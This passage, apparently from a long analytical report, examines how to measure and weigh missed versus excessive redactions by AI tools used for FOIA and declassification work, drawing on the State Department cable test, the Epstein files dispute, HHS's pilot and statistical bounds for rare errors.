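Another approach is to set each system's threshold so that it reaches a fixed recall, such as 99%, and compare precision. System A already has 99% recall, with 67% precision. We can't calculate B's precision at that level from its counts, because its operator would have to lower the threshold to catch another 480 sensitive items. If doing so added fewer than 480 over-redactions, B would have higher precision than A. This comparison is useful to a buyer who can adjust the threshold, since a good model may have a bad default. But *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) objects that the tester picks the threshold using the test answers. A user who applies that threshold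 to new documents may get a different recall.

Doctors often use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed for medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold t at which someone would choose to act:

**Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)**

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. Each unnecessary biopsy therefore cancels a quarter of a correctly detected cancer. In redaction, the corresponding weight is t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold probability, and it equals one divided by the cost ratio.

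Net benefit and expected cost always rank systems in the same order for the same test set and ratio. Ferrer prefers expected cost because dividing by that of the fixed policy with the lower expected cost gives a clear pass mark of 1. Net benefit may be easier to explain because it is measured in correct decisions. The table multiplies net benefit by n, so A's 989.5 is equivalent to 989.5 correct redactions with no over-redaction. The table also includes the improved version of B, which misses 300 sensitive items instead of 490.

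| Metric | A | B | Improved B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 | Improved B |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | Improved B |
| F2 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.74 | A |
| Total cost at 1 to 1 | 500 | 500 | 310 | Improved B |
| Total cost at 1,000 to 1 | 10,490 | 490,010 | 300,010 | A |
| Net benefit × n at 1 to 1 | 500 | 500 | 690 | Improved B |
| Net benefit × n at 1,000 to 1 | 989.5 | 510.0 | 700.0 | A |

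A is better than the improved B if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an over-redaction. F1 ranks the improved B first, so its ranking is wrong for anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad.

### When is it worth asking a person?

A system can also send an item to a reviewer. If one review costs C_review and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest policy is:

- Release without review if p < C_review / C_miss.
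- Mask without review if p > 1 − C_review / C_over.
- Otherwise, ask the reviewer.

Lawyers face the same choice when they must hand documents to an opponent but may withhold confidential communications with their client. Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani (2017), in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, balance the cost of reading each document against the cost of a mistake. They acknowledge the model's unrealistic assumptions, including that "people don't make mistakes" and that machines' estimates of how likely they are to be correct are accurate.

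In its declassification test, the State Department released cables that scored below 0.01, withheld those above 0.90 and left the rest to human reviewers. Under the rule above, these thresholds make sense if a wrong release counts as much as 100 reviews and a wrong withholding as much as 10. The department did not state those weights. In its slides, it said only that it adjusted the thresholds to balance risk against labour saved. The scores were poorly calibrated at the upper end. A calibrated model would be wrong about at most 10% of the cables it scored above 0.90, but reviewers disagreed with this one on 18.57%.

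Automatic release would have saved 48,707 reviews but produced 346 releases that conflicted with a reviewer's decision, or about 141 reviews saved per conflict. Automation is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from such a release is smaller than the benefit of avoiding 141 reviews. If a cable takes five minutes to read, which is only a guess, 141 reviews take just under 12 hours. Many officials would accept one mildly embarrassing release to save that time, but few would accept one that named a living informant.

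The figure of 141 could be too low, because some of the conflicts may have been the reviewers' mistakes. If half were, the department would have saved about 282 reviews for each truly wrong release. The figure is also an average, and if scores near 0.01 were calibrated, automatically releasing the cables just below that threshold would have saved only about 100 reviews per wrong release. If preventing one wrong release is worth 120 reviews, automatic release is still worthwhile overall, but the department should have set the threshold a little lower.

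Automatic withholding was a much worse trade-off. It would have saved 883 reviews but wrongly withheld 164 cables, or about five reviews saved per mistake.

Reviewers' own errors make review less valuable. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that allows for them. If q is the probability that the machine is right and r the probability that the result is still wrong after review, then review is worthwhile when:

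**q < 1 − r − C_review / C_error**

If r, the share of reviewed items that end up wrong, is 1% and a review costs a thousandth as much as an error, people should review only the items that the machine is less than 98.9% likely to have got right. But r can be tiny when few items are sensitive. A reviewer who overlooked a tenth of the exempt cables in the State Department's release pile would leave about 35 errors among 48,707 cables, or 0.07%. Even a fairly careless reviewer could therefore have prevented most of the 346 conflicts, provided they did not simply trust the model.

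### Can a finite ratio represent a permanent harm?

An error that nobody can undo can still be given a finite weight, because a harm can last for life and still be finite. Suppose that being named harms a witness five times as much each year as one over-redaction harms readers. If the witness lives another 40 years and the agency corrects the over-redaction after two, the ratio of total harms is (5 × 40) / (1 × 2), or 100. This is 20 times the yearly ratio because the harm to the witness lasts 20 times as long.

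If the cost of a miss were infinite, the threshold would fall to zero, and a system would have to mask every item with any chance of being sensitive. A and B would both have an infinite expected cost, so the metric could no longer distinguish 10 misses from 490. The only acceptable policy would be to release nothing. A very high finite ratio can have the same result, since masking everything has a lower expected cost than using A once a miss counts as more than about 9,850 over-redactions. Masking everything may be right for a list of informants, but an agency that treated every record this way could never publish anything.

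A stronger objection is that expected cost allows many small benefits to outweigh one grave harm. If exposing a witness counts as 1,000 times worse than a needless redaction, avoiding 1,001 needless redactions would justify exposing one more witness. Someone who thinks the agency owes that witness protection may reject the trade at any ratio. Raising the ratio makes such trades rarer but does not rule them out.

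### Capping the miss rate

An agency can instead set a maximum miss rate and choose the system that over-redacts least within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) recommends it for problems such as cancer diagnosis, where a doctor might insist on missing no more than 5% of cancers. With a maximum of 2%, system A passes and both versions of B fail, however little harmless text they mask. The agency still has to choose the maximum, but it no longer has to decide how many over-redactions a miss is worth.

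Van Calster and colleagues argue that a fixed minimum recall has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to reach it depends on the data. Suppose an agency has two collections of 100,000 items each, one with 10,000 sensitive items and the other with 100. In both, lowering the minimum recall from 99% to 98% would reduce the share of harmless items masked from 10% to 7%.

| | 10,000 sensitive items | 100 sensitive items |
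|---|---|---|
| Extra misses at the looser cap | 100 | 1 |
| Over-redactions avoided | 2,700 | 2,997 |
| Over-redactions avoided per extra miss | 27 | 2,997 |

By keeping the 1% cap, the agency treats one miss as at least as bad as 27 over-redactions in the first collection and 2,997 in the second. This difference is inconsistent if the agency wants to minimize total harm. The cap is easier to defend if the agency has promised everyone the same protection, since a witness's safety should not depend on how much harmless text surrounds the name.

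A system tuned to hit the cap exactly on the test set still has a real chance of exceeding it on new files, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out. The tester therefore has to aim below the cap to allow for chance.

Capping both kinds of error may be impossible if a system has to decide every case. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes a method that leaves some cases undecided and calculates each error rate only from the cases it decides. Rava and Gang tested it on data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, with a 25% limit on each error rate. A standard Neyman–Pearson classifier, which caps only one error rate, kept that rate below 25% in most trials, but the other was well above it. The new method kept both typical error rates below the limit but left some defendants unclassified.

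Their measure can mislead when a system refers many cases to people. By that measure, the State Department's model had a miss rate of 32.5%. If the department had sent every cable in the withholding pile to a reviewer, the rate would have risen to 100% without any more leaks, because the only exempt cables left for the model to decide would have been the 346 it released. A cap on misses as a share of all sensitive items is a better safeguard for such redaction systems.

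### The value of waiting

Neither a cap nor a cost ratio accounts for what an agency might learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Because development can't be undone, preserving the land keeps the choice open until more is known. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

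Suppose publishing a file is worth 10 units but has a 5% chance of exposing someone who is in danger, a harm of 100 units. The expected harm is 5, so publishing today is worth 10 − 5, or 5. Waiting a month reduces the value of publication to 9 but lets the agency find out whether anyone is in danger, and withhold the file if so. There is a 95% chance that it can publish safely, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. If the agency would learn nothing during the month, waiting would be worth only 9 − 5, or 4, and publishing at once would be better.

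Irreversibility matters even though all the costs in this example are finite. If the agency waits today, it can still publish the file next month, but it cannot take back a file it has already released. A metric that compares only masking and releasing leaves out this difference, so it makes immediate release look better than it is.

The Justice Department was in roughly this position with the Epstein files, since its list of victims kept growing during the review, though a legal deadline limited how long it could wait. Waiting has value only if someone uses the time to find out more. An agency that masks a name and never looks at it again gains nothing from being able to unmask it later, and readers still go without the name.

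### Who sets the ratio?

Experts can disagree about the ratio even for a single medical decision. Van Calster and colleagues discussed the ovarian tumour model with clinicians from several countries, whose views of a reasonable threshold ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, and at 40% it counts as 1.5 times as bad.

Agreeing on how to weigh the two errors is harder for redaction than for a biopsy because the errors harm different people. A man deciding on a biopsy would live with either a missed cancer or an unnecessary procedure, so his threshold is a reasonable guide to what matters to him. In redaction, a miss harms the person named and an over-redaction harms readers, while the agency that sets the threshold pays for the reviewers. The agency can save money by giving misses a low weight relative to over-redactions, which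 leaves witnesses to bear the risk, or avoid embarrassment by giving misses a high weight, which withholds more from readers.

These are good reasons to argue about the ratio in public, but refusing to state one does not avoid the choice. Any threshold on calibrated scores implies a ratio. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and an over-redaction are equally bad, and 0.01 implies that a miss is 99 times worse. With poorly calibrated scores, the operator doesn't know which ratio the threshold implies, which is worse than choosing a debatable one. An implied ratio may not reflect anyone's judgment, because the threshold may just be the software's default.

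Flores and colleagues suggest evaluating systems over a range of plausible ratios instead of a single value. An agency could ask victims' lawyers and the journalists who request its files for their ratios, and publish how much harm each tool does across that range. A lawyer who chose 10,000 and a journalist who chose 10 would both prefer system A to either version of B, but they would disagree about whether to use A at all, because at 10,000 to 1 it does slightly more harm than withholding the whole collection.

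## What harm does withholding too much do?

An agency can cut its miss rate to zero by releasing nothing, but the Freedom of Information Act exists to prevent that. Anyone can ask a federal agency for a record, and the agency must release it unless one of the law's exemptions applies. If only part of the record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. *Written Testimony of Daniel Z. Epstein* (2025), a law professor's Senate testimony, quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the law's basic purpose is "to ensure an informed citizenry".

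The duty to separate exempt text from the rest affects how a test should count errors. Suppose an agency withholds a 500-word page because it contains a witness's first name and surname. This is a correct redaction if the test counts pages, but if it counts words, the agency correctly masked 2 and over-redacted 498. A tool that ignored the duty on every page could still get a perfect score in a test that counted pages.

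### The dispute over the withheld Epstein records

The Justice Department exposed dozens of victims when it released the Epstein files, and critics say it also hid too much. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Representative Jamie Raskin's complaint about "tons of completely unnecessary redactions".

The Epstein Files Transparency Act lets the department withhold less than FOIA does. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in Katie Phang's lawsuit lists the five permitted grounds: victims' personal information, child sexual abuse material, information that would jeopardise an active investigation, images of death or injury, and properly classified secrets. The act forbids redactions to prevent embarrassment, reputational harm or political trouble, and the department must publish a written justification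 for every redaction.

On 30 January 2026, Todd Blanche told Congress that the department had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, which protect lawyers' advice and internal deliberation. None of these privileges is among the five grounds, but the department cited Supreme Court precedent for relying on them. It also said it had withheld nothing to avoid embarrassment. By late June it had not published the log of redactions that the act requires, so outsiders could not check either claim.

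Phang asked the court to deal first with a short list of items, including the masked senders and recipients of eight emails, the names of possible co-conspirators in two internal documents, and the FBI's notes from interviews with a woman who accused President Trump of assault. On 25 June Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to justify these decisions or reverse them, and to publish the log. His ruling was preliminary and found that Phang was likely to win. It rested partly on Blanche's failure to answer her claims, which Sullivan treated as an admission, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche’s DOJ flunks ‘stringent’ test* (2026). The ruling does not show that anyone independent had read the redacted text and found the redactions improper.

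The department replied on 2 July that its redactions were appropriate and that it had never knowingly broken the act. ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026) reports the department's reasons. Some of the masked names in the emails belonged to victims, whose messages can look disturbing out of context. The names in a 2007 draft indictment were already blacked out in the department's copy. The FBI's notes duplicated typed reports, and the department could not properly check them for victims' details because they were handwritten.

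The explanation for the emails is plausible, since people had already mistaken victims' friendly messages to Epstein for messages from willing associates. The explanation about handwriting is weaker. A text search can't check handwritten pages, but the request covered the notes behind only four interview reports, and a careful person could read those notes several times.

Only someone with the original can tell whether a blacked-out email address belongs to a victim or an accomplice, so needless redactions are harder for outsiders to count than missed ones. The Wall Street Journal, for example, found 43 exposed names with a search box. Officials therefore have a reason to redact too much, because a leaked name is easier to prove than a needless redaction. The redaction log would make needless redactions easier to challenge.

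Whether a redaction is an error can depend on which law applies. In its replies to two FOIA requests for the files, the department said the act had required "a much broader and less redacted release". A tool trained on ordinary FOIA decisions would probably have masked many names that the act made public, and a test scored against those decisions would have counted the masks as correct.

Phang told the court that the missing material was holding up half a dozen stories and costing her income from videos. The department called this a generalised grievance, but Sullivan accepted that she had probably been harmed. A more serious possibility is that the redactions protect people who took part in the abuse. Nobody can estimate that harm without knowing what was redacted. It would fall on the public and also on survivors, the same people a missed redaction can expose.

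The department also left foreign-language records unread, saying its first-level reviewers could not tell whether they were relevant. Sullivan rejected that explanation in September. On 28 October an appeals court refused to pause the review while the department appealed, because the department had not shown that it was "irreparably harmed by merely initiating review". The department only had to read the documents, whereas the FBI in the *Providence Journal* case had to hand them over. Machine translation could at least have helped sort the records, so AI might reduce withholding here.

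### Marshall's proposal

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (September 2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, proposed a framework for such uses of AI. He would first grade each use by the probability and severity of the harm it could do, a definition of risk he takes from the European Union's AI Act. Agencies would then test whether the tool promotes FOIA's aims, which he sums up as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. For example, an agency could measure whether an AI search tool shortens its response times.

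Marshall rates acknowledging requests, answering questions about their progress, and sorting and de-duplicating documents as low risk, and the decisions at the core of FOIA as high risk. The division is sensible, but de-duplication may deserve a higher rating. The Justice Department refused to release the FBI's notes partly because it considered them duplicates, so judging two documents to be the same can amount to withholding one of them.

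Response time should also be reported with the amount released, because an agency can answer quickly by masking anything doubtful. Marshall's statement of FOIA's aims includes both. A fair test would have to compare these measures with what the agency achieved before it had the tool.

Speed still matters a lot, because an agency that has not answered a request is withholding everything the requester asked for. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) reports that the average simple request took 48.5 days, up from 28 in 2016, while the backlog grew from 115,080 requests to 339,671. Agencies have cut their FOIA staff by 14% since President Trump returned to office. Marshall writes that many reporters now use FOIA only for books. For them, a tool that redacts slightly too much but produces a response within a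 week could be much better than a careful official who takes six months.

### What are agencies using?

Almost 20% of federal agencies use machine learning or AI to process requests, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Yildirim, summarising a Washington Post investigation from September 2026, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google redaction tool, the Interior Department uses one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses tools from a company called Veritone. The Department of Health and Human Services was developing one called FRED. Employees still review the tools' recommendations. Yildirim gives no error rate for any of the tools.

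David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy". But he also told Columbia Journalism Review that AI is especially helpful for finding records that a keyword search would miss. Finding more records increases what an agency might release, whereas redaction can only reduce it.

Marshall points out that few rules apply specifically to these tools. In 2024 a subcommittee he served on asked the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI in FOIA work, and the department has not done so. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, but its list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include FOIA processing.

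HHS has published more than most agencies. On 24 November 2026 it launched Radical Transparency, a website with tens of thousands of records. Six days later, Robles (2026) reported on the department's AI test in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a system the department calls "Super Intelligence", which searches for records, identifies duplicates and proposes redactions. In one run it processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page.

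In the overview, HHS reports an error rate of less than 5% but does not say what it counted. Up to about 7,400 redactions in this run could have been wrong if the rate is per redaction, or up to about 650 pages if it is per page. HHS does not separate misses from over-redactions. It says staff found no name, personal address or identifying number left readable in the pages they checked by hand, but not how many pages they checked. It gives no figure for needless redactions, although the test's stated aim is to release more.

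HHS also says that analysts review and approve every suggestion. At ten seconds for each of the 148,813 redactions, that review would take more than 400 hours, so either the eight-hour run saved less labour than it seems, or the review was very quick. An analyst who looks only at the suggested redactions can more easily notice a needless one than a missing one.

### Is over-redaction really reversible?

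An agency can remove a redaction years later, but it usually does so only if someone forces it to. Agencies answered roughly 600,000 requests with a partial release in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with fewer than 12,000 appeals in their backlog. The backlog doesn't include every appeal filed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most requesters accept what they get. They can't see what they would gain by appealing. Proactive releases, such as the ones HHS plans, may get even less scrutiny, because readers who object to a redaction would probably have to file a request before they could appeal.

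Even if most appeals succeed, they may restore little of the value readers lose to wrongful redactions. As an invented example, suppose requesters challenge 5% of an agency's wrongful redactions and win three quarters of those challenges, but the text is half as useful by the time the agency releases it. The appeals would then restore only about 2% of the lost value.

This weakens the case for very high cost ratios. The earlier ratio of 100 for naming a witness depended on the agency removing the redaction after two years. If nobody ever removes it and readers would have valued the text for as long as the harm to the witness lasts, the ratio is only 5.

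Deadlines can make the harm from over-redaction permanent too. The appeals court's October order came six days before the midterm elections and, as The Dispute Index notes, did not require the department to release any record. Anything in the foreign-language files that might have changed a vote will come out too late to do so. Similarly, if a redaction hides evidence that would have helped a defendant at trial, the defendant can't get back the years spent in prison, even if a court later overturns the conviction.

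An agency can also lose the unredacted original. The Justice Department said it could not find an unredacted version of its photocopy of the 2007 draft indictment. Another office may still have one. If none does, the redacted names cannot be recovered, and withholding them is as irreversible as leaking them would have been.

| Setting | Miss | Over-redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that a person checks before release | Reversible | Reversible |
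| Record on a public website | Permanent for the person named | Reversible if the agency has the original and someone asks |
| Record that bears on a vote or trial | Permanent for the person named | Often permanent for voters or the defendant once the date has passed |
| Record of which only the redacted copy survives | Permanent for the person named, if published | Permanent for every reader |

Missed redactions are usually seen as the irreversible error, and they are for the person whose name is published. For readers, withholding too much can be undone only if they can wait and someone is willing to press the agency. Historians often can wait, and some have obtained Cold War documents after decades of delay, but reporters, voters and defendants often can't.

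When wrongful disclosure and wrongful withholding would both be permanent, lowering the threshold for masking only moves the harm from one group to another. If a request is tied to a trial or election date, the agency would do better to have a person read its doubtful passages before those in requests that can wait.

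## How much testing does a claim of rare leaks need?

An agency needs evidence that its tool's miss rate stays below the rate it has decided to accept. Only the sensitive documents in a test can provide this evidence, because a tool cannot leak something harmless. If 100 of the 100,000 documents in a test are sensitive, the tool has had 100 chances to leak. The other 99,900 show only how much it over-redacts.

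### When the tool misses nothing

Suppose a tool misses each sensitive item with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of catching all n sensitive items in a test is (1 − p)^n. Even a tool that misses 1% of items has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 of them. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, we can set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

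**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

If a test of n sensitive items finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a miss. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

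Showing that recall is above 99.9% takes a test on about 3,000 sensitive items with no misses. In the State Department's test on cables from 1997, 3.47% of the cables were exempt from release. At that rate, a random sample would need about 86,000 documents to include 3,000 sensitive ones. If one document in a thousand were sensitive, the sample would need 3 million.

Most tests of AI safety are much smaller. The largest of eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests to chatbots, has 520. A system that fails once in a thousand trials has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur doesn't dismiss small tests, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

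### When the tool misses a few items

A rule that allows no misses will reject many good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 items. If the test finds k misses instead of none, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

**Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k**

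C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

| Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate, 3,000 sensitive items | Sensitive items needed to show 99.9% recall | Documents needed if 3.47% are sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 | 86,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 | 137,000 |
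| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 | 223,000 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 | 489,000 |

A good tool is less likely to fail a larger test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.01%, it has a 74% chance of passing the test in the first row and a 99% chance of passing the one in the third row, which allows up to three misses.

The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. It gives an interval of zero width when a system makes no errors, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson intervals, along with the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. An agency that has promised a maximum miss rate may still prefer the exact interval, because its extra width makes it less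 likely to understate the miss rate.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and Kaur shows how to replace it with a judgment of how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose an official thinks a tool's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, and considers deploying it at the higher rate 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it at the lower rate. The official should then ask for 9,204 sensitive items without a miss, about three times as many as the rule of three requires.

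### The State Department's 3,014 cables

After using its model on the 1998 cables, the State Department flagged 3,014 of them for quality control. If these had been a random sample of the 72,891 cables marked for release, and reviewers had found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 3/3,014, or about 0.1%, which would still have allowed up to about 73 cables to be released in error.

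The department's slides establish neither condition, because they give no sampling method and no count of errors. They also describe the 3,014 as coming from 76,820 cables, about 2,500 more than the model had decided, and do not explain the difference.

The later poster by Stehle and colleagues shows that neither condition held. The model had marked only 1,587 of the checked cables for release and the other 1,427 for withholding. Reviewers disagreed with one or two of the releases. The exact upper bound is about 220 bad releases if they disagreed with one, and about 290 if they disagreed with two.

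### Sampling what the tool let through

Lawyers have long used a similar check. When a company must hand over the documents relevant to a lawsuit, software can separate the likely relevant ones from a discard pile. Lawyers then read a random sample of the discard pile to see what the software missed. They call the relevant share of that pile **elusion**:

**Elusion = FN / (FN + TN)**

The equivalent in redaction or declassification is to sample the release pile. Elusion, the share of that pile that should have been withheld, is usually much lower than the miss rate because it divides the misses by everything in the pile, most of which is harmless.

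ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, works through an example with a discard pile of 100,000 documents in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. Lawyers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, so elusion, the share of the pile that is relevant, is probably between 0.06% and 0.81%, or 60 to 810 documents. The software had already found about 4,000 relevant documents, which puts recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, between 83% and 99%. ACEDS considers this range adequate for defending the search in court, but an agency about to publish the pile would need a much narrower one.

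The same calculation changes how to read the State Department's second check, which found about ten conflicts among 2,037 releases. The exact 95% interval for the error rate is 0.24% to 0.90%. Across the roughly 97,000 decisions that the department accepted from the model, that would mean 230 to 870 bad releases. The department exempted about 2,400 cables from that year. If all of those were truly exempt and the reviewers were right about the ten conflicts, the department's recall was roughly 75% to 90%.

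Finding no missed documents in a sample can also be misleading. Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples may contain no misses and so suggest perfect recall. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers came to favor samples of 2,399 documents because a sample that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting this margin implies recall is known just as precisely. If a sample of 2,399 from 100,000 unflagged documents contains no misses, the full set could still contain 125. Recall would then be at least 97% if the tool had caught 4,000 sensitive documents, but could be as low as 44% if it had caught 100.

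Proving very high recall this way takes a lot of reading. If 4,000 sensitive documents were caught, recall of 99.9% allows at most four misses in the pile. To rule out five or more with 95% confidence, someone would have to read about 45,000 of the 100,000 documents and find no sensitive ones, because a random 45% sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of the five (0.55^5).

An elusion test is much better at detecting large failures than rare leaks. If a tool misses a whole category of sensitive documents that makes up 1% of the release pile, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already coded as relevant. Any that turn out to be irrelevant would otherwise inflate recall.

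### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which items are sensitive. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, found that their own reference labels for notes from a Texas children's hospital omitted many local identifiers, such as the hospital's initials and codes for its operating rooms. On ten notes, adding the overlooked identifiers raised the total from 1,531 to 1,758, and the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. At those rates, the model caught about 1,490 identifiers under both sets of labels, so nearly all the additions were misses that the first test had not counted.

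The researchers chose those ten notes because the models' output differed most from the labels on them, so recall would probably fall less across all 100 notes. The fall on the ten notes is still over 100 times the 0.1% miss rate that a careful agency might want to demonstrate.

The usual remedy is for two people to label every record and a third to settle their disagreements. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a tool for Greek medical notes, did this with 500 notes. The two sets of labels differed on only 31 of about 7,900 identifiers. But a tool with a miss rate of 0.1% would miss only about eight of the 7,900, so even these few disagreements could decide whether it passed.

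Two annotators can also overlook the same thing. Running several different tools over the records and having people check whatever any of them flags would find more of what the annotators missed. If only the tool under test suggests corrections, as happened with most of the relabelling behind Privacy Filter's higher score, anything that both the tool and the annotators missed stays hidden.

### Clustered misses

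The rule of three treats every item as an independent trial. When misses cluster, 3,000 items from 300 documents provide less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the average number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With ten items per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 items give about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. If the test finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate roughly doubles, to 0.19%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

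The Greek tool removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, or 96.59%, with a published 95% interval of 96.16% to 96.96%. Treating the identifiers as independent gives this interval, although there were about 16 per note. If removal outcomes within a note had a correlation of 0.1, an illustrative value, the interval would widen to about 96.0% to 97.2%.

Much stronger clustering is possible. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated clusters of 100 to 300 closely related cases. The 95% intervals that ignored the clustering often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals calculated from the variation between clusters came close to 95%. Their method does not handle a measured recall of exactly 100%, because a test with no misses shows no variation in recall between clusters.

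When misses cluster within documents, a tester can count documents instead of individual misses. If a tool misses nothing in 300 independent documents, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence limit of about 1% on the share of similar documents that contain a miss, however strongly misses cluster within each one. If the same author wrote many of the documents, the tester should count authors instead.

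### Live files differ from test files

Kaur points out that a clean test sets no upper limit on the miss rate in use unless the tester can say how the test files relate to the live ones. Both the records and the rules about what is sensitive can change. Jeffery Charlston wrote for the American Historical Association that the State Department retrained its model to account for new topics in the 1998 cables and for what had become sensitive by 2023. The department's 2024 presentation lists noticing "topic drift over time" as one reason to keep people involved.

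An agency can keep drawing random samples from its live files, but few of the sampled documents will be sensitive. It can also plant invented names and case numbers in copies of live records. Planting 3,000 such items takes far less work than reading 86,000 documents to find 3,000 real ones, and the agency already knows the correct answer for each planted item. The resulting bound applies only to items like those planted, so they need to include rare surnames, spelled-out digits and indirect descriptions as well as ordinary names.

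### Tests that developers use more than once

A developer who keeps testing a tool until it passes will eventually succeed. If a tool misses 0.1% of items and each test contains 3,000 new ones, it has a 5% chance of missing nothing in any one test and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. A buyer who tests ten such tools and picks one with no misses faces the same problem. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this bias in legal work, where teams sample the discard pile, resume the search if they find anything relevant, and sample again.

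Tuning a tool on the same notes used to test it causes a similar problem. Palacios and colleagues studied the model's misses and wrote better instructions for it, which raised recall from 95.8% to 97.5% on the same notes. They acknowledge that this gain may not carry over to new notes.

The 3/n bound still holds if the developer lowers a single threshold until the tool catches every test item. If more than 0.1% of sensitive items score below the new threshold, the chance that none of the 3,000 test items did is at most 5%. The bound fails when the developer also tries different models or prompts on the same items. The remedy is to settle the model, prompt and threshold first, then test once on records that nobody has used for development.

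Developers who want to check results during testing need a bound that stays valid when they do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. The classic estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If ten kinds of leak have each appeared once in 5,000 records, the estimated chance that the next record contains a new kind is about 0.2%. The paper's upper bound remains valid even if the developer checks after every record and stops when the bound is low enough. Someone still has to decide when two leaks are of the same kind, and a broad definition will make new kinds look rarer.

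### Can targeted sampling reduce the work?

Failures are often concentrated in a few kinds of input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 100,000 variations of each of several simple maths problems. In one problem, about 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method draws a sample, shifts the next one towards inputs like those that failed, and repeats. It corrects for this by giving less weight to inputs it was more likely to pick. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates of how often models give harmful answers, using about ten times fewer samples.

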